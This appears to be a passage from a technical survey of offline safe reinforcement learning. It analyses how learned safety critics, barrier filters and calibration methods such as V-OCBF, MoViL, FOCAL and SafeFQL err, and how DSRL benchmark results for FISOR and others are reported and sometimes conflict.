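The value V is at or below 0 if some policy can earn at least the target return z without failing. After each reward r, the target becomes z′ = (z − r)/γ. In each state, the method searches for the largest z that keeps V at or below 0, then trains the policy to choose actions that are safe for that target. A penalty keeps the policy close to a flow model of the recorded actions.

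To separate the effects of the new value and the new policy, the experiments included a version with FISOR's value and the same flow policy. This version earned less reward than the full method on seven of nine tasks and had a higher cost on seven. On the boat task, most of the improvement came from the policy. Switching standard FISOR to the flow policy cut its normalized cost from 0.86 to 0.13, and the full method cut it to 0.

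If the critic underestimates V near the boundary, the search for the largest z picks a target reward that the system can't earn safely. *EpiFlow* attributes its remaining costs to sparse data in this region. The method also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic.

### Correcting an existing controller

A designer who already has a useful controller may want to change its actions only when necessary. Tayal and colleagues do this with V-OCBF. They learn a barrier function B, which is at or below 0 in safe states, with the discounted avoid backup. The value of the recorded next state replaces the minimum over actions, and an expectile favours the safer outcomes. At run time, the filter takes the controller's proposed action u_ref and finds the closest action u that satisfies a limit on the rate at which B rises:

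minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to ∇B(s) · (f(s) + g(s)u) ≤ −κB(s).

Here f(s) is how the state changes without control, g(s) is how the control changes it, and κ is a positive constant, the simplest choice the method allows. The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of B. If B is −0.2 and κ is 1 per second, B may rise by at most 0.2 per second. At the boundary, where B = 0, B cannot rise. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

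For example, suppose B rises at a rate of 0.5 + 0.8u, where u is the acceleration, and the controller outputs u = 1. B would then rise by 1.3 per second, which is above the limit of 0.2. The closest action that meets the limit is u = −0.375, so the filter brakes gently. If the brakes can't supply this deceleration, the program has no solution and the designer needs a separate emergency action.

The filter needs f and g, which V-OCBF estimates from recorded transitions with a neural network. Tayal and colleagues don't use this model to train B, because they would be training on predicted outcomes of actions that the dataset lacks. The quadratic program can still choose such an action at run time, though. In the model, an action's effect is proportional to its size, so it may extrapolate from gentle braking to hard braking even where the tyres would lose their grip. If braking in the example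 were only half as effective as predicted, B would rise by 0.35 per second instead of 0.2.

The method was tested on the simulated ground vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. The barriers in the table correct a policy that imitates the recordings, while FISOR uses its own policy.

| Method | Safe episodes | Safe-set volume |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 48.92% | 42.51% |
| Conservative barrier | 93.56% | 90.94% |
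| FISOR | 95.78% | 90.14% |
| Barrier trained through learned dynamics | 94.64% | – |
| V-OCBF, learned dynamics at run time | 98.28% | 92.57% |
| V-OCBF, true dynamics at run time | 99.52% | – |

The filter made a very unsafe controller safe in all but 1.72% of episodes. Using the true dynamics reduced that to 0.48%, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from the run-time model rather than the barrier. The standard deviations are just over half a percentage point, so the exact share caused by the model is uncertain. The differences in safe-set volume are small, and Tayal and colleagues report no spread for them.

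The test also favoured the run-time model, because the randomly steered recordings included the sharp turns that a filter needs.

A filter can also lose reward by restricting a controller that never learned to work within the constraint. In the *EpiFlow* experiments, V-OCBF and FISOR both had zero cost on a running-robot task, but V-OCBF's reward was 0.43 and FISOR's was 0.77. On the boat task, V-OCBF had zero cost and a reward of 0.59, while FISOR had a cost of 0.86 and a reward of 0.73.

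The formal guarantee requires an exact barrier and exact dynamics. Tayal and colleagues state that their learned barrier is not a verified certificate and that they didn't train it for worst-case disturbances.

### Approving or replacing single actions

MoViL does not need derivatives or a model of the dynamics at run time. If its classifiers reject the policy's proposed action, it compares that action with nine random variations of it and uses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

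MoViL doesn't check whether the replacement passes the safety test, so it can execute the action it has just rejected if that action has the lowest predicted cost. The cost critic estimates the total discounted cost if the drivers' usual behaviour follows the action, whereas the safety classifiers estimate whether the next state allows a safe continuation.

These two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose one candidate leads to a state where braking would prevent a crash, but 80% of drivers crash on the next step. With a crash cost of 1 and the discount of 0.95 that Wang and Zhang use, its predicted cost is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Another candidate makes a crash unavoidable, but only after nine steps, so its predicted cost is 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63. MoViL would choose the second candidate, even though only the first leaves a way to avoid a crash. Comparing costs only among candidates that pass the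 safety test could prevent this mistake, if the classifiers correctly classify the first candidate as safe.

The candidates may also not include the action that would prevent failure. They are drawn from a normal distribution centered on the policy's usual action. If hard braking is three standard deviations away, the chance that at least one of nine variations brakes that hard is about 1.2%. Wang and Zhang use the same nine variations at every decision, so the next step doesn't provide a new sample. Adding a separate emergency action, such as full braking, would avoid this problem if the dataset shows what that action does.

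### How candidate selection favours critic errors

Generating more candidate actions makes it more likely that one of them is safe, but also more likely that the critic underestimates the hazard of an unsafe one. The same effect makes the minimum over unseen actions unreliable during training.

Suppose all 16 candidates have a true hazard of 0.5 and are therefore unsafe. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate looks safe if its error is −0.5 or lower, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 16 looks safe is

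1 − 0.841¹⁶ ≈ 94%.

The lowest of the 16 estimates averages about −0.38, so the selected action usually looks safe by some margin. If no action can prevent failure from that state, the choice doesn't affect the outcome. But if a safe action exists that the policy didn't propose, the false approval prevents the system from switching to an emergency action that would have worked.

The chance of picking a safe action also depends on the rule for choosing among the candidates. Suppose one of the 16 is safe, with a true hazard of −0.5, and the other 15 still have a hazard of 0.5. Choosing the lowest estimated hazard, as FISOR does, picks the safe action about 59% of the time. Choosing the highest reward among the approved candidates, as FOCAL does, picks it about 31% of the time if reward is unrelated to safety, and less often if riskier actions earn more reward.

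Keeping candidates close to the data makes false approvals less likely because the critic is usually more accurate there. Halving the standard deviation of the critic's errors to 0.25 lowers the chance that it approves at least one of 16 unsafe candidates from 94% to 31%. Staying close to the data helps least in emergencies, because most datasets have few examples of them.

Real errors are also correlated, because the same network gives similar actions similar estimates. Sixteen nearly identical candidates therefore give the critic fewer independent chances to make a mistake. The table shows the effect with the original standard deviation of 0.5.

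| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one of 16 unsafe candidates looks safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 1 | 16% |

Correlation also has a disadvantage, because if the critic is wrong about one candidate, it is probably wrong about the others. It may also repeat the error on the next step, since the state has hardly changed. Using the higher of two hazard estimates, as FISOR and FOCAL do, would reduce the 94% to about 34% if all errors were independent. Two networks trained on the same recordings probably share many errors, so the actual reduction is likely to be smaller.

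Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 64 on five tasks and found no sign that using more made FOCAL less safe. The cost fell from 0.40 to 0 on a hopping-robot task and from 0.50 to 0.31 on a walking-robot task, and it was always 0 on the other three. FOCAL's candidates come from a model of the recorded actions, so they probably stay close to the data and have correlated errors. Even a single candidate met the cost limit on all five tasks, so the results don't show what happens when most candidates are unsafe.

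Their analysis of individual decisions found more errors. On the three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had approved the executed action in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps before a violation in the same episode. Some of those approvals may have been correct, because the policy could have made the mistake that led to the violation at a later step.

The false alarms suggest the critic's errors are strongly correlated across candidates. FOCAL executes a rejected action only if all 16 candidates fail the check, and this happened in 9% to 32% of the steps with no later violation, depending on the task. If each candidate were safe and had an independent 50% chance of being wrongly rejected, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 steps. Some candidates may have been unsafe, but independent errors are unlikely to explain rates this high.

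A designer can check for this selection effect without running the system. At recorded states shortly before crashes, the designer generates 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidate actions and counts how often the critic approves at least one. A steep rise in that rate could mean that the larger sets contain real escapes, so the designer can then measure how far the approved and rejected actions are from the nearest recorded action in a similar state. If the approved actions are mostly farther away, the critic is probably approving them in error.

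## Setting the approval threshold and testing the critic

So far, the critic has approved a state or action when its value is at or below 0. A designer can lower that threshold to allow for the critic's errors. With only a fixed dataset, the designer has to choose the threshold using recordings held out of training.

Held-out recordings measure false alarms better than unsafe approvals, because they can show that a state was safe but rarely that no sequence of actions could have succeeded from it. They do reveal an unsafe approval when the critic approves a recorded action that led directly to a failure.

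### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold reduces unsafe approvals but adds false alarms. Suppose a designer has 1,000 test states, 900 known to be safe and 100 known to be unsafe. The last three columns give the weighted error total when an unsafe approval counts 10, 50 or 500 times as much as a false alarm, with the lowest total in bold.

| Threshold | Unsafe approvals | False alarms | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 50:1 | Cost at 500:1 |
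|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 145 | 545 | 5,045 |
| −0.2 | 4 | 90 | **130** | 290 | 2,090 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 180 | 190 | **230** | 680 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 | **400** |

The best threshold also depends on how often the system meets unsafe states. If 1% of the states in use are unsafe, instead of 10%, the best threshold at 50:1 is 0. A designer who uses a test set full of near misses would therefore choose a threshold that is too strict for ordinary driving.

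The designer can calculate the threshold when the labels are −1 and M. Let p be the probability that an action fails at once, and let an unsafe approval be R times as bad as a false alarm. Approving has an expected loss of pR and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p, so approval is better when p ≤ 1/(R + 1). A critic with a threshold of 0 approves actions with p ≤ 1/(M + 1), which corresponds to R = M. For M = 25 and R = 50, the right threshold is 26/51 − 1 ≈ −0.49. This calculation works only if the critic's averages are accurate.

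If the critic wrongly gives a hopeless state the lowest possible value, −1, every threshold that approves any state also approves that one, so changing the threshold cannot correct the mistake. A lower threshold also refuses some viable states, even when the critic is exact. In the braking example, a threshold of −0.5 refuses (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2).

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the critic's values on held-out cases. Its guarantee holds for any critic, however badly trained, although a bad critic will end up refusing nearly everything. To limit unsafe approvals, a designer would:

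1. Collect n unsafe cases that are independent of one another and of the training data.
2. Compute the critic's value for each.
3. Choose the highest acceptable rate of unsafe approvals, α, and round α(n + 1) down to a whole number k.
4. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold.
5. Approve a new case only if its value is below that threshold.

If a new unsafe case comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The critic approves the case only if its value takes one of the first k places. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

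With 99 unsafe cases and α = 5%, k is 5. With fewer than 19 unsafe cases at the same α, k is 0 and the critic can't approve anything. Lowering α to 0.1% raises the minimum from 19 unsafe cases to 999.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. With 99 cases, about one set in 20 produces a threshold whose true rate of unsafe approvals is above 9%.

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping a new case with a calibration case would make no statistical difference. Consecutive states in a recording break this assumption because they are nearly identical. Ten thousand states from 50 crashes are closer to 50 independent cases than to 10,000, so taking one state from each trajectory is safer.

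Acting on the critic also breaks the assumption, because the new controller reaches different states than the drivers did. Suppose the critic rejects unsafe slow approaches to a wall but approves fast ones, which make up 5% of the unsafe calibration cases. If a faster controller makes fast approaches in half of its unsafe cases, the share of unsafe cases that the critic approves rises from 5% to 50%.

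### How Safe Flow Q-Learning sets its threshold

Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *Safe Flow Q-Learning*, apply a related test to an offline critic. Their method, SafeFQL, learns a hazard critic with an expectile and trains a policy that produces an action in one step. Training pushes the policy toward higher reward when the critic rates its action as safe, and toward lower hazard otherwise. At run time, the policy executes its action without a further check.

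The calibration tests whether the finished policy stays safe from the states that the critic approves. It has five steps:

1. Sample N states with a critic value at or below 0.
2. Find the worst failure margin the policy meets from each one.
3. Find the lowest critic value among the states from which the policy failed.
4. List evenly spaced thresholds between that value and 0, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for each.
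5. Keep a threshold whose limit meets the target.

If the policy fails from k of the N states, the upper limit ε is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N, and β is the accepted probability that the true failure rate is above ε.

The resulting threshold was 0 for a simulated boat and for three of five robots with a speed limit. For the other two, it was −0.07 (Hopper) and −0.04 (Walker2D). Each robot's margin is its speed minus its limit. Hopper's limit is 0.74, so its correction is roughly a tenth of the limit, ignoring discounting.

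Tayal and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that the critic's boundary was already reasonably good. But a small sample or a lenient target could also produce zeros, and they don't report N, β or the target failure rate.

The method also requires the outcomes of running the new policy, which a fixed dataset doesn't contain. Tayal and colleagues call these outcomes the rollout cost but don't explain how to obtain them without running the policy. This calibration is therefore not offline unless the recordings come from the same policy.

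The theorem has two problems. It establishes only that the critic's own value is below 0 on the approved set, which is true by definition for any threshold below 0. The useful result, that the policy rarely fails from those states, appears one step earlier in the proof. The theorem also applies only to a threshold fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the sampled failures to decide which thresholds to try. Choosing the threshold on one batch of runs and testing it on another would avoid this mismatch.

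The printed backup, max{h(s), γV(s′)}, makes a threshold of 0 hard to interpret. Li and colleagues showed that the exact solution of this form gives every viable state the value 0, so requiring V < 0 would reject them all. Unfinished training can hide the problem. For example, if a parked vehicle has h = −1 and its value starts at −1, that value is still about −0.37 after 100 backups at γ = 0.99. Which states are approved then depends partly on how long the critic trained.

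SafeFQL's policy had no collisions from 500 random starting states in the boat task and earned more reward than every other method in the comparison. On the five robots, it had the lowest costs, and the highest reward among methods with similar costs. An episode took 0.14 seconds of computation, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for FISOR.

The boat data were ample, with 2,500 trajectories of random steering from starting points spread evenly over the whole area. The boat's state has only two variables, so a grid solution would have given both of the critic's error rates with little computation, but the published results cover only the policy. Tayal and colleagues no longer mention the calibration in the abstract they prepared for a conference in August 2026.

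### How many clean runs a small failure rate needs

If no run fails, k is 0 and the equation above reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ = β. For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ε is approximately 3/N. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 independent runs if none fail, and more with each failure.

| Failures observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
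|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

SafeFQL had no collisions in 500 boat runs, so its true collision rate could be as high as about 0.6%. In the cost example, a threshold of −0.6 approved none of the 100 unsafe states tested, but it could still approve up to 3% of unsafe states overall.

A run is a whole episode from a fresh starting state, not a time step, and it must start from a state that the chosen threshold approves. If only 1,000 of 3,000 starting states have values below −0.5, observing no failures limits the failure rate for that threshold to 0.3%, not 0.1%. Testing ten thresholds on the same runs, with the 5% error probability divided equally among them, raises the number of failure-free runs needed from 2,995 to about 5,300.

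Held-out recordings can serve as these runs only if they come from the controller that will be in charge. For example, a company with 3,000 independent logs of its emergency braking system could use them to test a critic that predicts whether that system will succeed, provided that the emergencies in the logs resemble future ones. Testing a critic for a newly trained policy requires running that policy.

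### Calibrating with new runs

When new runs are possible but take a lot of time or resources, choosing their starting states well can reduce the number needed. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) test this on a simulated race in which one drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate. They start from a learned reach-avoid value and correct it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between measured points.

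Their method first runs the policy from a small set of random states and keeps them for calibration. It then takes several thousand untested states and repeatedly picks the one where the model is likely to be wrong, usually close to the boundary. It runs the policy from that state, adds the outcome to the model and uses the calibration set to correct its estimate of the remaining errors. It stops when the corrected estimate is below a limit everywhere.

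Ordinary conformal guarantees don't cover this procedure, because each sample depends on the results of earlier ones. Deglurkar and colleagues instead build on Pick-to-Learn, an algorithm that derives an error bound from the number of examples selected. The fewer states their method picks, the tighter the bound.

The tests varied only two to four of the 12 state variables at a time and held the rest fixed. With two variables, the method needed at most 222 runs when it succeeded. It guaranteed, with about 90% confidence, that the model misclassifies no more than roughly 10% of states. The bound rose to 17% with three variables and 21% with four.

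These guarantees are weak for a safety system. At the same confidence, testing a fixed critic on 222 runs would bound unsafe approvals at about 1% if every run succeeded. However, that test would not measure false alarms, whereas the Pick-to-Learn bound covers both kinds of error and allows the model to change during the test.

Deglurkar and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that only move the threshold of the learned value. One version of the earlier methods gave much tighter bounds on unsafe approvals, between 0.3% and 1.5%, but used the most runs. Moving the threshold worked worst in a part of the state space that the original training had rarely visited, where the approved region had the wrong shape and no single threshold could fix it. Their method could change the shape, and it generally balanced the two error rates better.

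The comparison favours the new method because it left out random seeds on which that method needed more than 70 picks. The correct answers came from running one policy, so a "false alarm" in this test is a state that was flagged as unsafe but from which that policy succeeds. A state from which only a better policy would succeed counts as unsafe.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most papers on offline safety methods report results on DSRL but neither of the critic's error rates. Liu, Guo and colleagues built DSRL from three simulators (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

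| Suite | Tasks | Recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium: reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing objects, circling, moving under a speed limit | 21 | 51,709 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym: running and circling | 8 | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive: driving on three road types in three traffic densities | 9 | 9,000 |

To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe-learning algorithms online under different cost limits and pooled their trajectories. They then removed trajectories whose total reward and cost were close to those of many others. The datasets therefore include both cautious and reckless behaviour by design, unlike logs from a fleet of careful drivers.

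The benchmark scores a policy by running it in the simulator. Its normalized cost is

(C + e) / (κ + e),

where C is the average total cost of an episode, κ is the allowed limit and e is a small number that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues call a policy safe if the result is at or below 1. In the standard protocol, researchers average over three limits, three training runs and 20 episodes for each. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the limits as 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium.

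A policy can score 1, and so count as safe, while taking many unsafe steps. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 10, a policy passes with ten unsafe steps in every episode, or with 100 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Averaging scores over several limits allows even more violations. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a policy with a cost of 15 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Its average of 0.875 counts as safe, although its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion restricts average episode cost and doesn't test safety in each state.

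Even a reported cost of 0.00 is weak evidence of safety. It is usually an average over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. With a cost limit of 5, one unsafe step across all 60 episodes gives a normalized cost of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00. Even if there were no violations, the 60 episodes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%. For each trained policy, 20 episodes without a violation are consistent with a rate as high as about 14%.

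The score also doesn't distinguish between the critic's two errors. A false alarm shows up only as lost reward, which could equally come from a poor policy. An unsafe approval shows up only if the policy acts on it and a violation follows before the episode ends. The policy may also be safe for reasons unrelated to the critic. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a policy that imitated the safe trajectories without a critic had an average cost of 0.60 on Safety-Gymnasium and 0.84 on Bullet-Safety-Gym. CPQ passed on MetaDrive with a cost of 0.05, but its reward was −0.06, which is what a car scores when it hardly drives.

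Liu and colleagues found that methods based on learned costs were sometimes too risky and sometimes too cautious, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating safety offline. They also provide filters that thin the data, delete trajectories within a chosen range of reward and cost, or relabel high-cost trajectories as low-cost. Most methods had lower costs with more data, while mislabelled trajectories made several of them much worse. The filters select whole trajectories by their total reward and cost, so none of them removes a particular action that prevents failure while leaving the rest of the data intact.

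### Scores for FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL

The three methods use stricter cost limits than the standard protocol. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. allow a cost of 5 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, while Wang and Zhang allow 10. The table lists the approximate cost per episode, calculated by multiplying each normalized cost by its limit.

| Method | Limit | Bullet reward | Bullet normalized cost | Bullet cost per episode | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive normalized cost | MetaDrive cost per episode |
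|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| FOCAL | 5 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| MoViL | 10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

On Bullet-Safety-Gym, MoViL's normalized cost is less than half of FISOR's, but most of that gap comes from their different cost limits. Their costs per episode are close, at 0.4 and 0.5. On MetaDrive, MoViL is clearly better than FISOR on both reward and cost.

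On Safety-Gymnasium, both other methods have a limit of 10. FISOR's published averages are a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0.35, and FOCAL's are 0.47 and 0.39, but they cover different sets of nine tasks. On FOCAL's nine, Keswani and colleagues list FISOR at a reward of 0.33 and a cost of 0.39, so FOCAL earned more reward at the same average cost.

A method's average cost can be within the safety limit even when one of its trained policies exceeds it. On CarGoal2, where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, FOCAL's mean cost over three training runs is 0.65, which counts as safe, but the standard deviation is 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so three values can have this mean and spread only if one is about 1.9 and the other two are close to 0. So one of the three trained policies had nearly twice the allowed cost.

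### Two different results for FISOR

On MetaDrive's easy roads with dense traffic, Zheng and colleagues report a normalized cost of 0.25 for FISOR at a limit of 5, while Wang and Zhang report 1.26 at a limit of 10. Normalized cost is the cost per episode divided by the limit, so doubling the limit should have halved the score to about 0.13. The costs per episode are about 1.25 and 12.6, a tenfold difference that changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The reported costs for FISOR also differ on other tasks.

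| Task | Reward, Zheng and colleagues | Reward, Wang and Zhang | Cost per episode, Zheng and colleagues | Cost per episode, Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy road, dense traffic | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.25 | 12.6 |
| Easy road, average traffic | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 6.7 |
| Medium road, average traffic | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hard road, dense traffic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 7.6 |

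Wang and Zhang's figures give a higher cost per episode on six of the nine driving tasks and a lower one on three.

The cost limit can't have changed FISOR's behaviour, because FISOR doesn't use one in training. A mistake in converting the costs wouldn't fully explain the difference, since the reward on the easy road with dense traffic also rose, from 0.36 to 0.52. The two results seem to come from policies that drove differently.

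Ordinary variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the difference. Keswani and colleagues list FISOR's cost on this task as 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is equivalent to about 0.75 in cost per episode. The two results are 15 of those standard deviations apart, although a standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. The FISOR averages Keswani and colleagues list match the original ones on each task, so they probably don't come from an independent repeat.

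Wang and Zhang's table also probably mixes cost limits. Its CPQ results on BallRun, BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle are identical in both reward and cost to those Zheng and colleagues reported at a limit of 5. New runs at a limit of 10 would be very unlikely to reproduce all eight numbers to two decimal places. Mixed limits still don't explain FISOR's result. If the 1.26 also referred to a limit of 5, the cost per episode would be 6.3, five times the original figure.

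The published evidence doesn't identify the cause. FISOR's normalized cost on AntRun also varies between papers: Zheng and colleagues report 0.03, Wang and Zhang report 0.76, and Tao and colleagues report 2.31. Anyone choosing between these methods should rerun them with the same code, cost limit and starting states, and record the cost of every episode.

### What to report

A test report for a reach-avoid critic should let a reader estimate how often the critic would be wrong in a different system or under a different threshold. It should include:

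1. **Both error rates**, with the number of safe and unsafe test states behind each. The Dubins car test is a useful model, since it showed that FISOR's errors were all false alarms.
2. **A grid reference** wherever the state has few enough variables, up to about five. For larger systems, run the policy from states that the critic refuses as well as from those it approves, and make clear that the results describe that policy.
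3. **Error rates by data density**, grouped by the distance from each test state to the nearest record. At least one test should delete a saving action from the data and keep everything else.
4. **The worst cases as well as the means**: the worst training run, the worst episode and the share of episodes with any violation. Costs per episode should appear next to normalized costs, with the limit.
5. **The number of independent runs** and the upper limit on the failure rate that they support.
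6. **How the designer chose the threshold**, on which data, and whether those data also appear in the final test.
7. **The same policy without the critic**, to show how much of the safety comes from the critic.
8. **The origin of every competing result**, whether a new run or a copied figure, and the cost limit behind it.
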